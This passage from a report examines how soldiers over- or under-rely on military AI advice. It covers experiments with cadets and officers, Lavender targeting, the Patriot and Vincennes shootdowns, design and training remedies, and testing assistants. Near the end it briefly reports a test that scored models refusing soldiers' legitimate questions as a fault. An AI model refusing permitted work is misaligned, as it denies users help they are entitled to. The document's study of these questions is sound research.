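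The paper also reports that cadets changed their answers in 8.5 per cent of cases when the researchers described the adviser as well tested and in 4.6 per cent when they described it as still in testing. Whether the adviser was an AI or a human made little difference. (The paper's summary table gives higher overall switching rates, 14 per cent for cadets and 23 per cent for the public, and the text does not explain the discrepancy.) Here too, chance decided whether the advice was right under either description, so the "well tested" adviser was no more accurate than the other. Kahn and colleagues take the cadets' response as a sign of calibrated trust, but the cadets were responding to an assurance about testing. That is reasonable when the assurance is honest, but a vendor's unfounded assurance would presumably have had the same effect.

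### Why the cadets did better

Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and training with AI made the cadets more careful, but acknowledge that their study cannot prove it. Cadets were not randomly assigned to receive the training, and they differed from the public sample in many other ways. Of the cadets, 72 per cent were male, compared with 43 per cent of the public sample, and 59 per cent had a background in science or engineering, compared with 36 per cent. The cadets all attended one American academy, while the public sample came from nine countries. Only 236 of the 529 invited cadets completed the survey, for a small amount of course credit.

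Timing is another possible explanation. The public took the survey in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, and ChatGPT appeared only at the end of 2022. Kahn and colleagues argue that this doesn't matter much, since identifying an aircraft requires no knowledge of technology and the average person still knows little about AI. The first point is sound for recognising the aircraft, but the experiment measures how people treat AI advice, and a student in 2025 may have spent two years watching chatbots make things up. Giving the same task to civilian students in 2025 would have been a simple way to test whether timing mattered.

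The regression doesn't identify a cause either. Neither background in AI nor practice score had a detectable effect once the regression controlled for each person's group. But Horowitz and Kahn's theory predicts a curve, and the later regression tested only for a straight-line effect of AI background, so it could have missed a rise followed by a fall.

Cadets followed wrong AI advice less than half as often as the public did, although the two groups reported similar trust in AI (0.61 for cadets and 0.59 for the public, on a scale from zero to one). Their views on AI's accuracy were more consistent with this result. The public tended to agree that AI is, on balance, more accurate than humans, while slightly more cadets disagreed than agreed.

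### Decisions to strike

*Black Box Warfare* (2026), by Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross, reports two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. Participants had to decide on strikes, a more serious decision than identifying an aircraft in a survey. The researchers rebuilt the interface and functions of a real AI targeting system. Some participants received intelligence from this system and others from human intelligence officers.

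Shereshevsky explains that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the intelligence came from people rather than AI, especially when the strike would cause a lot of collateral damage. He and his colleagues found no evidence of automation bias. When participants received more detailed information, the gap in approval between human and AI sources disappeared. The claim in the study's abstract is weaker, only that explanatory features reduced the aversion to AI intelligence. Participants in the second experiment saw three pieces of source data for each strike, according to a reader's summary posted on Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026).

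This result is direct evidence against the claim that soldiers automatically approve whatever a targeting system recommends. It is weaker evidence that they rely on such systems too little, because lower approval for AI intelligence is algorithm aversion only if that intelligence is at least as good as the human kind. An officer who knows that a new system makes more mistakes than experienced analysts should hesitate more before acting on its intelligence, particularly when civilians may die. The comparison shows that participants treated the two sources differently, but judging which group was closer to the right level of approval would require the number of lawful and unlawful strikes each group approved.

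A closed gap is ambiguous for the same reason. Detailed sources might have helped participants recognise good recommendations, or might only have made the AI seem as credible as a human analyst. Better recognition would lead participants to approve more sound strikes and reject more bad ones, while added credibility would lead them to approve more of both. According to the abstract, the explanations promoted "more thoughtful evaluations", which favours the first interpretation.

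According to the reader's summary, male participants, political conservatives and people who felt vengeful towards the enemy also approved more strikes. If that is right, approval could depend on who reviews a recommendation as well as on how its source is labelled. A study that changes only the label would not identify an officer who approves nearly everything from either source.

American officers also report more caution about lethal uses. In *AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko (2026) surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023, most of them aged between 36 and 55. In a conjoint experiment, each officer rated nine hypothetical packages of randomly varied features, including purpose, precision, human control, casualties and regulation. Lushenko could then estimate how much each feature mattered by comparing ratings across packages.

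On a scale from zero to one, officers' average trust was 0.70 for AI with the highest precision, 0.62 for the middle level and 0.59 for the lowest. Trust averaged 0.68 for AI used to collect intelligence, about 0.07 higher than for AI used in strikes. Officers also trusted AI more when it operated under international regulation and when humans kept some control. These effects are modest. On the original five-point scale, trust differed by less than half a point between the highest and lowest precision levels.

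Lushenko presents the results as evidence about AI in strategic decision-making. But the officers in the experiment considered a new "AI-enabled military technology" that the Army uses in a large war, on a ground, air or space platform. Many readers would picture a weapon or a drone. The officers may well feel the same way about a system that advises a general, but they weren't asked to take advice in the experiment. The scenario also stated how precise the technology was, which an officer with a real assistant often doesn't know. The results help show what senior officers would want before they adopt a system, but not whether they would notice a wrong answer from it.

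### Advice about what a soldier can already see

*Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, by Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues, reports an experiment in which 81 officer cadets at the Australian Defence Force Academy showed neither automation bias nor algorithm aversion. Each cadet operated a simulated remote weapon while watching 12 video clips, each about 20 seconds long, in which an unknown person approached or walked past a friendly soldier. The cadet could shoot by clicking the mouse, but only after positively identifying hostile intent.

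In some clips the person carried a rifle or a gun, and in others a camera or a phone. Some clips were plain, while others had boxes and correct or incorrect labels, like those object-recognition software adds. The researchers also varied the person's clothing in one set of clips and gender in the other.

The labels made no detectable difference. Dobos and colleagues suggest that the cadets trusted their own eyes and gave the software little weight. This undermines the assumption that soldiers will pay attention to such tools, which is shared by optimists, who expect the tools to prevent mistaken killings, and pessimists, who expect them to weaken soldiers' moral judgement.

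The experiment was small, however, with 81 cadets making 972 decisions, or about 324 for each kind of clip if the conditions were evenly balanced. If cadets were right about 80 per cent of the time, the experiment would more likely than not have missed a true difference of five percentage points between two conditions. A difference of that size would affect many people in a real campaign with thousands of such decisions.

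The result also applies mainly to advice that a soldier can check at a glance. A label beside a visible camera adds almost nothing to what the soldier sees, but when a system reports that an unseen building contains a weapons store, that report is most of what the user knows about the building. The easy rounds of the aircraft task were closer to the Australian clips, since participants could see the picture. A logistics officer who asks about Route B can't see the road, so the cadets' indifference to labels gives little reason to expect that she would ignore a wrong answer.

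### Learning from late results

The aircraft task gave participants no feedback on the AI's performance during the test. In a headquarters, feedback often arrives late and after several tools have contributed to a decision. Parakh and Feigh (2026) studied this situation in *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback*, using 26 video-game players who were not recruited as soldiers.

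Each player commanded a naval force with five aircraft and had two AI advisers. One recommended how many aircraft should defend the player's carrier, and the other how many should attack the enemy's carrier. Players made a decision every minute for up to seven minutes, with 30 seconds to enter each one, while the game kept running. A box showed the result at the end. Everyone played six games that counted.

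Neither adviser gave the best possible advice, but the defensive adviser's mistakes mattered more. It tended to recommend sending several aircraft as soon as the enemy arrived, whereas players scored better when they waited and sent aircraft gradually. Players often responded to a loss by delaying their attacks and keeping the same approach to defence, even though the timing of attacks had much less effect on the score. They became more cautious overall after heavy losses but showed no clear shift after mild ones.

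Parakh and Feigh call this biased error attribution. They infer it from the players' moves, so some players may have delayed their attacks for other reasons, such as keeping aircraft in reserve. Twenty-six players are also too few to show how common the mistake is. But staffs that use several assistants do face this problem. Suppose a battery runs out of shells after one tool has forecast its needs, another has drafted the order and a third has chosen the route. The staff may stop trusting the route planner because the delivery was the last thing to go wrong, even though the forecast was too low from the start. They would then reject a sound route planner, which is algorithm aversion, and keep relying on a faulty forecasting tool, which is automation bias.

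### Lavender and the 20-second approvals

Press accounts of the war in Gaza describe much greater reliance than any of these experiments found. Lavender is an Israeli system that searches databases of suspected combatants and helps generate target recommendations. In a passage that a reader quotes on Schneier on Security, *Black Box Warfare* recounts press reports that Lavender identified more than 37,000 targets in the early weeks of the campaign, and that many operators came to trust it so much that they approved its suggestions in as little as 20 seconds.

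At that speed, officers would have needed about 206 hours to review all 37,000 suggestions. At ten minutes each, they would have needed nearly 6,200 hours, the equivalent of more than 100 people working 60 hours each. The number of suggestions alone would therefore have put heavy pressure on reviewers to be quick, whatever they thought of the software.

This account is disputed. Kahn and colleagues, citing a December 2024 Washington Post report, think the early reports were probably wrong that operators had only seconds to decide on a strike. In their view, the use of Lavender reflected the confidence levels that Israeli commanders had chosen to accept under their rules of engagement. According to an article in the legal journal *JUSTICE*, only a commander can make the final decision to use force in the Israeli military.

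Some of these objections are consistent with the original reports, since a commander can make the final decision in 20 seconds. A short review also doesn't prove automation bias. An officer who has already studied a target for an hour may need only a moment to confirm a recommendation, while another may spend ten minutes reading a file that contains only the system's conclusions. To measure reliance, an investigator would need to know how many recommendations the officers accepted and rejected, and how many in each group were wrong. Neither these press accounts nor the replies to them include those numbers.

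The claim about the confidence levels commanders chose matters more than the argument over seconds. If senior officers decided to accept targets that the system rated only probable, and told their staff to process them quickly, the staff could approve wrong targets by following policy, even if they did not trust the software too much. Kahn and colleagues make a similar point about procedures that require personnel to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants. An experiment in which each participant decides alone, with no orders about how to treat the AI, cannot detect this kind of over-reliance.

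### From a survey to combat

Soldiers may be cautious in surveys but careless in war, but comparing Lavender with the Israeli experiments can't establish this because so many conditions differ. Study participants know that researchers are watching, so they may take more care than usual or choose the answer that looks responsible. They also aren't under fire, haven't been awake for 30 hours, and don't have a commander waiting for a list of targets.

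Some of these differences would make soldiers rely more on the machine. A tired officer with hundreds of recommendations to review has less time to check each one. Soldiers may also scrutinise a system that has worked well for months less than participants scrutinise one they first used ten minutes ago. The aircraft experiments were unlikely to produce this effect, because each person saw at most ten pieces of advice and about half were wrong, an error rate no army would accept in an assistant.

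Other conditions would make soldiers less likely to rely on AI advice. Shereshevsky argues that people are often reluctant to rely on machines when the risks are high, and targeting decisions are among the riskiest. Soldiers who have seen a system kill the wrong people may refuse to use it again, and a survey that only describes civilian deaths can't reproduce that experience.

Past accidents have involved both too much reliance on automation and too little. Horowitz and Kahn cite two accidents in 2003 in which Patriot air-defence systems contributed to three deaths. The automated tracking and identification systems failed, and established practice favoured the automatic settings. Kahn and colleagues cite the American cruiser *Vincennes*, which shot down Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988. By their account, the ship's combat system correctly identified the aircraft as an airliner, but the crew,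 under extreme stress, rejected that information. Crews in combat can therefore make either error, and a few famous accidents can't show which is more common.

Another limitation is that Kahn and colleagues measured only one form of automation bias, errors of commission, in which a person follows wrong advice. They could not measure errors of omission, in which a person fails to act because the system has raised no alarm. In the aircraft task, participants who received no advice had no chance to revise their answer. For an assistant that summarises intelligence, omission may be the greater danger, as with the missed report of mines on Route B.

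The studies also measure different things. Horowitz and Kahn counted changed answers, *Black Box Warfare* compared approvals of strikes, Dobos and colleagues looked at shots, and Lushenko recorded stated trust. An officer could distrust AI in Lushenko's survey, approve fewer strikes on its advice in the Israeli experiment, and still accept its wrong identification of an aircraft when she had only seven seconds to examine it. The balance between the biases probably depends on the task, the system and what the user can check, so it would be a mistake to judge which is stronger by counting the studies that found each one.

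The participants are also a narrow group. Kahn and colleagues propose repeating their experiment with non-commissioned officers, other services and mid-career officers, who may respond differently from cadets in their early twenties. The advice was also narrow, consisting mostly of a label, a number or a targeting recommendation, whereas a language-model assistant produces paragraphs of fluent text, often with citations. These experiments did not test whether soldiers find such text easier to believe.

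Even if armies logged each officer's first judgement, the system's advice and the final decision, they would still need to find out whether the officer or the system was right. Investigators can sometimes establish whom a strike killed. But when an officer rejects a recommendation, usually nobody investigates the target further, so the log doesn't show whether the rejection was correct. This makes algorithm aversion even harder to measure in war than automation bias.

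## How design, training and procedure change reliance

Investigators know who was right in three shootdowns by American air-defence crews, because each target turned out to be a friendly or civilian aircraft. Two were the Army's Patriot accidents in 2003. In the third, the Navy cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988.

### Two Patriot shootdowns

On the night of 22 March 2003, a Patriot missile destroyed a British Tornado that was descending towards its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the RAF inquiry, which reconstructed the sequence:

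1. The Patriot crew was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles. Its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so it could reach battalion headquarters only through a neighbouring battery and knew little about other aircraft in the area.
2. The Tornado's descent matched the software's criteria for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The criteria covered such missiles worldwide, and the inquiry thought the Army should have narrowed them to the threat from Iraq.
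3. A symbol on the radar screen showed a missile coming straight at the battery.
4. The crew sent an IFF ("identification friend or foe") query, which friendly aircraft answer automatically. The Tornado did not answer, probably because of a power failure that the cockpit did not display. The battery also lacked the codes for a simpler, unencrypted query that all coalition aircraft used.
5. The crew fired in self-defence, as its rules of engagement allowed.

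The RAF inquiry found that the Patriot crew had about a minute to decide. If the crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as the aircraft's flight path changed. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007), a review for the Army Research Laboratory, puts the decision time at less than 10 seconds. The two times may be measured from different moments. The inquiry had access to the flight recorder and witness statements, while Hawley mentions his figure in passing.

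American investigators attributed the misidentification to the Tornado's faulty IFF, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The RAF inquiry listed eight contributory factors, including Patriot crews' training to react quickly, engage early and trust the system.

Eleven days later, two Navy F/A-18 Hornets were flying over central Iraq on their way back to their carrier. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reports that one Patriot battery mistook a Hornet for an Iraqi missile and told its command centre, which recorded the track as a missile. Seconds later, a second battery made the same mistake and concluded that the missile was heading for it. The operators treated the second report as independent confirmation, and the command centre ordered the launch of two missiles, which killed the pilot. But both batteries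 used the same type of system and could easily have shared its faults.

Even a very low error rate was dangerous in this war. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, counted nine ballistic-missile engagements and some 41,000 coalition flights. If the software had caught every missile and wrongly flagged one flight in 1,000, it would have raised nine true alarms and 41 false ones, so only 18 per cent of its alarms would have been right. Patriot crews actually shot down only two friendly aircraft, but those were two of the 11 engagements by US units. The board judged that largely automatic operation suited heavy missile attacks but was a poor fit for this war.

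Both cases are common examples of automation bias, but the Tornado is a doubtful one. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) includes it, yet the paper's definition requires accessible evidence that the machine is wrong. The crew that fired on the Tornado had hardly any, since the IFF query had seemed to confirm the threat. More vigilance would have helped mainly by making the crew wait.

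### The *Vincennes*

On 3 July 1988, the *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian vessels when Iran Air Flight 655 took off. The ship was one of the first with Aegis, a system that tracks aircraft and guides missiles against them. CSET describes the crew as under extreme stress. Intelligence had warned of an attack that weekend, and an Iraqi jet had hit another American ship, the *Stark*, a year earlier.

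According to CSET, Aegis identified the plane as a climbing civilian aircraft, but the crew reported a descending military aircraft. The ship fired, killing nearly 300 people.

The shootdown happened even though the system was correct and a human made the decision. CSET does not specify whether Aegis displayed the word "civilian" or only data from which the crew could have worked that out. If the screen showed a clear label, the crew overlooked or rejected a correct answer and needed a reason to reconsider. If the crew had to combine altitude readings and radio codes during a battle, a clearer display might have been enough to prevent the shootdown.

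### One kind of machine, two organisations

Patriot and Aegis have very similar automatic functions. In both, software can identify an aircraft, recommend an engagement or fire by itself unless a person stops it. CSET uses them to argue that an organisation can build a bias for or against automation into its routines:

| | Army and Patriot | Navy and Aegis |
|---|---|---|
| Usual way of operating | Guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement the default | Doctrine preferred human decisions |
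| Identifying aircraft | A small crew relied heavily on the system's classification | Several qualified sailors took part, and could do the work by hand |
| Training | Investigators criticised it as "rote drills" | A 1991 manual warned that IFF equipment might malfunction |

Patriot's success in the 1991 Gulf War strengthened the Army's trust in it. According to Hawley, operational tests had shown that the software could misclassify aircraft, but the crews' training did not include this warning. The crews were also often inexperienced. CSET adds that in some of the 2003 incidents, a person had to confirm the engagement and did so on a misidentified track.

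The comparison has weaknesses. The Navy manual dates from three years after the *Vincennes* shootdown, so its warnings may have been a response to that disaster. It also instructs crews to assume that an aircraft is hostile if it gives no correct IFF reply and time is short. A crew following that rule could also have shot down the Tornado. And a handful of accidents can't show which service had the lower error rate, particularly as the two faced different threats. But the comparison does show that two services can buy the same functions and use them differently.

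The Army later moved towards the Navy's arrangement. It tried out a fire coordination centre, similar to the combat information centre on an Aegis cruiser, because two people in a van could no longer handle engagement decisions alone. A brigade staff could similarly have someone outside the planning cell compare the assistant's route with other information. This takes another person's time and adds little if that person reads only the assistant's summary.

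### Showing sources

If an assistant displays the evidence behind its answer, the user can check whether the evidence supports it. For "Route B is open", the logistics officer would see the road reports, their dates and any stretch of road they don't cover. A Patriot display could have listed the criteria that the Tornado met and included a note that a descending aircraft could also meet them.

The Israeli strike experiments only weakly support this remedy, because the detailed information that closed the approval gap may not have improved decisions. Research on explanations gives a stronger reason for caution. Jovchevski and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Vered and others in which explanations did not consistently stop people from accepting wrong suggestions, and sometimes made them more likely to accept them. Dzindolet and colleagues had earlier found that explanations tend to increase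 trust.

One reason may be that people judge reasoning more favorably when they think it comes from a computer. In a 1998 experiment by Dijkstra and others, 84 students rated identical reasoning as more objective and rational when it was attributed to an expert system than to a person.

If a staff can have either the assistant's source or its explanation, but not both, it should choose the source. A dated road report exists independently of the assistant's conclusion, whereas a language model can write a persuasive explanation for a wrong answer as easily as for a right one. Because reading a full report takes minutes, the display should show the report's date and decisive sentence beside the answer, with the full document one click away.

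### Stating confidence

The officer should be able to use a confidence figure to decide which answers to check first. Parasuraman and Manzey found in a 2010 review, cited by Jovchevski and colleagues, that automation bias tends to be worse when users get no feedback on the system's confidence in each case, and when a system recommends an action rather than only supporting the analysis. These findings favour a display that reads "last report 26 hours old, 70 per cent likely to be open" over one that reads "send the convoy by Route B".

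The figure helps only if it is right for the conditions. In the Patriot example above, the system classified 99.9 per cent of friendly flights correctly, yet most of its alarms were false. A crew that saw "99.9 per cent" beside the symbol would have had strong reason to fire. A useful figure would have to account for the number of friendly aircraft in the sky, and someone would have to update it as the air campaign changed.

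Reading a confidence figure takes the user a second or two, but this remedy requires much more work from the developer, who has to check whether answers marked 70 per cent are right about 70 per cent of the time. Without that check, the staff is better off with plain facts such as the age of the report. Commanders who see a number are also tempted to set a cut-off and stop reviewing anything above it.

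### Asking for the user's judgement first

The software could hide its advice until the officer has entered her own view of Route B. Her view would then be independent of the assistant's answer, as the formula for disagreements requires, and the unit would have a record for measuring appropriate reliance.

There is little direct evidence that this order improves decisions. Cadets in the aircraft-identification experiments followed wrong advice at a low rate, and they might have done worse if they had seen the AI's answer first. But everyone answered before seeing any advice, so the effect of the procedure is unknown.

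The crew of the *Vincennes* believed that an attack was coming, and correct data did not change their minds. Making people commit to an answer early could similarly encourage them to defend it. It would be safer to ask for a provisional judgement and one observation that would change it, such as "blocked, unless the engineers have cleared the landslide".

If recording a judgement takes 30 seconds, recording one for each of 50 answers a day takes 25 minutes. That is too much time to spend on routine questions, but 30 seconds is reasonable for each of the few answers that send people into danger. Recording a judgement is also pointless when the user knows nothing about the matter, because a guess adds no information.

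### Prompting a search for contrary evidence

In a 1992 flight-simulator study by Mosier and colleagues, an automated checklist recommended that pilots shut down an engine that was not on fire. Although cockpit instruments contradicted this advice, three-quarters of the pilots shut the engine down, compared with a quarter of those using a traditional checklist. Jovchevski and colleagues, who recount the study, distinguish weak automation bias, in which people don't look at the contrary evidence, from strong automation bias, in which they see it and follow the machine anyway.

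They propose two tools. A "reflection machine" shows the user questions, such as which reports the recommendation leaves out or whether another reading fits the facts. A "defeater" shows the user a specific reason for doubt. An undercutting defeater challenges the basis of the recommendation, as in "the newest road report is from yesterday". A rebutting defeater gives evidence for a different recommendation, as in "a patrol reported mines on Route B at 14:00".

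Both kinds of defeater could have helped the battery's crew in the Tornado case. An undercutting defeater would have been that the battery lacked the codes for one of its two IFF checks, so the lack of a reply was weaker evidence than usual that the aircraft was hostile. A rebutting defeater would have been that the track matched the published speeds and heights for aircraft returning to the nearby air base. Someone would have had to load those procedures into the system beforehand because the battery had poor communications.

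The case for these tools is mostly theoretical. Jovchevski and colleagues cite prototypes in medicine and public safety, and research suggesting that reflection prompts can strengthen critical thinking, but they give no figures for errors avoided. They argue that a reflection machine is less likely than other software to cause automation bias itself, because it asks questions instead of stating facts. This argument is only partly convincing, because an officer in a hurry could easily take a question like "Have you considered that Route C is faster?" as advice.

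They also concede that too many defeaters could overload users or become a formality. CSET describes how the driver in the first fatal American crash involving Tesla's Autopilot, in 2016, had ignored several alerts to keep his hands on the wheel. Tesla made its alerts more prominent in a December 2023 recall of two million cars, and four months later regulators opened an investigation into whether the change worked. Users will probably also ignore a prompt that appears with every answer. They are more likely to heed one that appears only when the software has found conflicting evidence, but the software can miss conflicts, and users may take the lack of a prompt as reassurance.

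### Practice with known errors

Patriot crews had trained on standard threats and had little practice at recognising false alarms. After the shootdowns, the Defense Science Board recommended training them on confusing scenarios containing "unbriefed surprises" (quoted by Hawley). To train people who use an AI staff assistant, an instructor could plant an outdated manual or a citation that does not support the sentence beside it, or remove a report, and afterwards show the trainees what each of them missed.

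Planted errors give people experience of an assistant's mistakes that they would otherwise gain very slowly. The officer whose 99 per cent accurate assistant makes one error every two days would normally take 20 days to see ten errors, but an exercise can show her ten in an afternoon. Instructors should tell her the real error rate at the end, or she may reject good advice in the field because she expects errors as often as in training. The planted errors also need to resemble the ones the assistant actually makes, so instructors need results from tests of the assistant.

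The evidence comes from accidents, which can show that training was poor but not how much better training would have helped. During a later operational test of revised Patriot software, Hawley's team found that crews had completed the scheduled training without meeting their performance targets, and that friendly-fire errors like those of 2003 were still far too frequent. Much of the training had again focused on completing events. His account supports more demanding practice, but it also shows that an army can easily buy new software without providing that practice.

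People also need to maintain the skills that the machine has taken over. According to an Army briefing reported in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), Patriot officers had trained mainly for ballistic missiles for 12 years, and some of the skills they needed to track other aircraft had atrophied. CSET describes a similar concern about Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009 after ice disrupted its speed readings, the autopilot shut off and the crew stalled the plane. Regular days without the assistant would slow this loss of skill, but work would be slower on those days.

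Training also goes out of date when the software changes. Boeing added a stabilising system called MCAS to its 737 Max without communicating the change well to pilots, who did not respond to its malfunctions as the company had assumed. Two crashes killed 346 people. Developers update language models far more often than aircraft controls, so someone who took a course last year may have trained on a different version of the assistant.

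### Rules on who may override

An Airbus prevents the pilot from flying it beyond what the airframe can safely take, while a Boeing warns the pilot but allows it. CSET notes that both makers have strong safety records and concludes that having a consistent, well-explained rule matters more than whether the rule gives final control to the pilot or the aircraft. Two companies are a small sample, but the conclusion is plausible, because a pilot in an emergency has to know which rule applies.

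Sometimes a person should monitor an automated system without intervening. *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* (Kahn, 2025) gives the example of F/A-18 pilots during a catapult launch from a carrier. Under the flight manual, they must keep their hands off the stick and watch closely, because the computer sets the correct angle and manual corrections make a crash more likely. A launch is a narrow, well-tested task that the aircraft performs the same way every time. Judging whether Route B is open is not that kind of task, so the example gives no reason to bar the logistics officer from overriding her assistant.

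A rule can formally allow operators to override a recommendation but discourage them from doing so. If they have to write a page to reject one and press a button to accept it, they will accept more recommendations, especially at the end of a shift. Jovchevski and colleagues warn that this kind of arrangement makes the machine's answer the standard against which people must defend their judgement. A fairer rule would require one line of reasoning for either accepting or rejecting a recommendation on important decisions.

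What staff are held accountable for also affects how they rely on automation. In a study by Skitka and colleagues, people who had to answer for their accuracy or overall performance missed fewer problems and followed wrong advice less often. Those who had to answer only for a separate tracking task did not improve. A headquarters that grades its officers on orders processed per hour should therefore expect less checking. Punishing every wrong decision may instead lead to delay and paperwork. Jovchevski and colleagues note that other researchers doubt how well accountability works.

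### When a delay is worth its cost

Most of these remedies deliberately slow the user down, which designers call friction. Supporters argue that people accept an answer too easily when accepting it takes less effort than thinking. Critics reply that a soldier who stops to reflect may be killed before she finishes. Either side can be right, depending on what the user could learn during the delay and what the delay would risk.

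As in the rule for acting on warnings, *p* is the chance that an alarm is real, and *F* and *M* are the costs of a false alarm (here, shooting down a friendly aircraft) and a miss. Suppose that waiting gives the crew a chance *r* of discovering a false alarm, and a chance *q* of firing too late at a real missile. Waiting is worthwhile when:

(1 − *p*)*rF* > *pqM*

If an alarm is as likely to be false as true, and waiting 20 seconds would expose 80 per cent of false alarms but let through 10 per cent of real missiles, the crew should wait unless a missile hit would be more than eight times as bad as shooting down a friendly aircraft. In a heavy missile attack, 95 per cent of alarms might be real, and the same delay might let half of the missiles through. The crew should then wait only if shooting down a friendly aircraft would be more than about 12 times as bad as a missile hit.

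The Tornado was closer to the first case, since friendly aircraft vastly outnumbered missiles and the target's flight path was about to change, while the nine ballistic-missile engagements were closer to the second. Patriot crews engaged every ballistic missile that threatened a defended area, and none of those missiles did any damage. Automatic operation may have contributed to that success, but a single rule for both threats would have been wrong for one of them.

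Jovchevski and colleagues accept that their tools need at least some spare time, so they suggest that people reflect before an operation or at an early decision point, when nobody has to act within seconds. An air-defence unit could decide in advance how to treat aircraft that don't answer an IFF query near a friendly base. A logistics officer usually has more time, and can spend five minutes on a telephone call if a convoy isn't leaving for two hours.

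### When human approval counts as a check

Officials often answer worries about military AI by promising to keep a "human in the loop", meaning that a person must approve the machine's recommendation. Kahn argues that the phrase creates a false sense of security, and the three shootdowns bear her out. Approval can catch errors only if the person has information, time and authority:

| Decision | Information | Time | Authority to refuse |
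|---|---|---|---|
| Tornado | A missile symbol and no IFF reply | About a minute, or under 10 seconds | Yes, but training favoured firing early |
| Hornet | Matching reports from two batteries of the same type | Short, with seconds between the reports | Yes, at the command centre |
| *Vincennes* | Correct, by CSET's account | Short, during a battle with other ships | Yes |
| Convoy on Route B | Two sentences from the assistant | Ten minutes | Yes, unless the commander has already promised the fuel |

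To judge an AI's recommendation, an officer needs information from outside the recommendation itself. If she sees only "Route B is open", she has no grounds to approve or refuse it. She needs the reports, their dates, a way to reach the engineers, and enough skill to interpret what she learns.

The time a proper check takes limits how many decisions one person can review, however good the interface is. If a check takes two minutes, one person can make 30 checked decisions an hour. At that rate, the Army's hoped-for 1,000 targeting decisions an hour would require at least 34 people doing nothing but checking, compared with the 20 people in the Maven cell. An army can hire more reviewers, shorten the check, or accept that most approvals are a formality, in which case it should not call the process human control.

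Jovchevski and colleagues argue that if Israeli analysts could not reasonably have checked Lavender's targets, the resulting deaths were due to wrongful use of the system, not automation bias. On that view, responsibility lies largely with whoever set the pace of the work.

An officer who may legally reject an AI's recommendation but expects a reprimand for delaying a convoy has less authority in practice than the rules grant. A commander can test for this by including some recommendations known to be wrong in an exercise, then observing whether anyone rejects them and how the staff treats anyone who does.

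Design limits all three conditions before anyone uses the system. ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), which calls for military AI to be certified before contracts are signed, argues that the conditions for meaningful oversight are largely fixed once a system is in service. Patriot supports much of this, since the same human problems appeared in the later test despite wide-ranging software changes. But "fixed" is too strong for a staff assistant, because a unit can change its training, add a reviewer or forbid certain uses within a week. It probably can't make a supplier's model show sources that the software never recorded, which is a good reason to ask for source records in the contract.

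Jovchevski and colleagues argue that a decision to kill needs an adequate reason as well as a check for errors, and that a system's having usually been right is not an adequate reason to override contrary evidence and take a life. This standard is reasonable for moral judgements, such as whether expected civilian harm is excessive, because a record of correct identifications has no bearing on them. It is harder to apply to facts, because an officer who can't see inside a building has to rely on the record of some source, human or machine. The officer should ask how that source has performed on similar buildings.

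## Testing the assistant on its own

An officer can learn how well an assistant has answered questions like hers only if someone has already asked it many such questions and marked the answers. Testers usually start without users because software can answer the same question hundreds of times at little cost.

### From a stated use to a test

The testers first write down what the assistant is for, including who will ask it questions, what they will ask and what evidence it will have. "Supports logistics" is too vague to test. A testable purpose would be "tells a brigade logistics officer whether loaded fuel trucks can use a named road in the next six hours, using the reports in the headquarters' files".

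Testers could give the assistant 1,000 questions about roads from past exercises, each with the files as they stood when someone asked it, so that the assistant can't read reports that arrived later. The test should include difficult conditions, such as late reports, contradictory reports and two roads with similar names. The files won't contain the answer to some questions, and the assistant should then respond that it can't tell.

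Each question needs a reference answer that testers count as right. For questions about roads, this answer should come from what engineers or drivers later found on the ground. If testers take it from the reports, they measure only how faithfully the assistant repeats the reports.

Testers also have to decide in advance which errors they will accept. Two assistants might each make 40 errors in 1,000 answers, which makes both 96 per cent accurate. The first calls five blocked roads open and 35 open roads blocked, and the second reverses those numbers. If an unnecessary detour counts as one penalty point and sending a convoy down a blocked road counts as ten, the first assistant gets 85 points and the second gets 355. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) uses a weighted score of this kind in a civilian test of software that detects emergencies in images. NIST's *Public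 Safety Visual Event Recognition* (2026) specifies the task, the inputs, the form of the output, the dataset and the scoring rule at the top of its first page.

Finally, the answers need marking. A program can mark a one-word answer such as "open" or "blocked", but a paragraph of advice needs an expert. Two experts may disagree, so both should mark some of the same answers and report how often they agree. A language model can mark thousands of answers cheaply, as one did in EdgeRunner AI's tests, but it may make the same mistakes as the assistant, so people should check a sample of its marks.

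### Why a general benchmark is not enough

Developers often advertise their models with scores on general benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or problems. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) argues that benchmarks such as MMLU, TruthfulQA and HumanEval suit commercial uses because they measure factual recall, reasoning and programming. These benchmarks are a poor guide to military planning, where people dispute what a good decision is and there is rarely a single correct answer.

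The question about Route B has a correct answer, but a benchmark can't replace the road test. Benchmarks usually test only the language model, so they can't show when a search returns yesterday's road report.

Tests can differ in what they count as a good answer. EdgeRunner's researchers counted it as a fault when a model refused a soldier's legitimate question. Drinkall describes a 2025 study by Mavi and others that gave models unlawful targeting orders and counted refusals as a sign of legal compliance. A model that refused everything would come last in EdgeRunner's test and first in the other. Benchmarks are useful for cutting a list of 20 candidate models to three, which the testers can try on the real task.

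### Twenty answers to one crisis

When there is no reference answer, testers can at least check whether a model gives the same advice twice. Shrivastava, Hullman and Lamparth (2024) did this in *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations*, using a fictional crisis between the United States and China over Taiwan. They tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and four OpenAI models (GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini). Newer models have since overtaken all five, so the scores are out of date, but the method is still useful.

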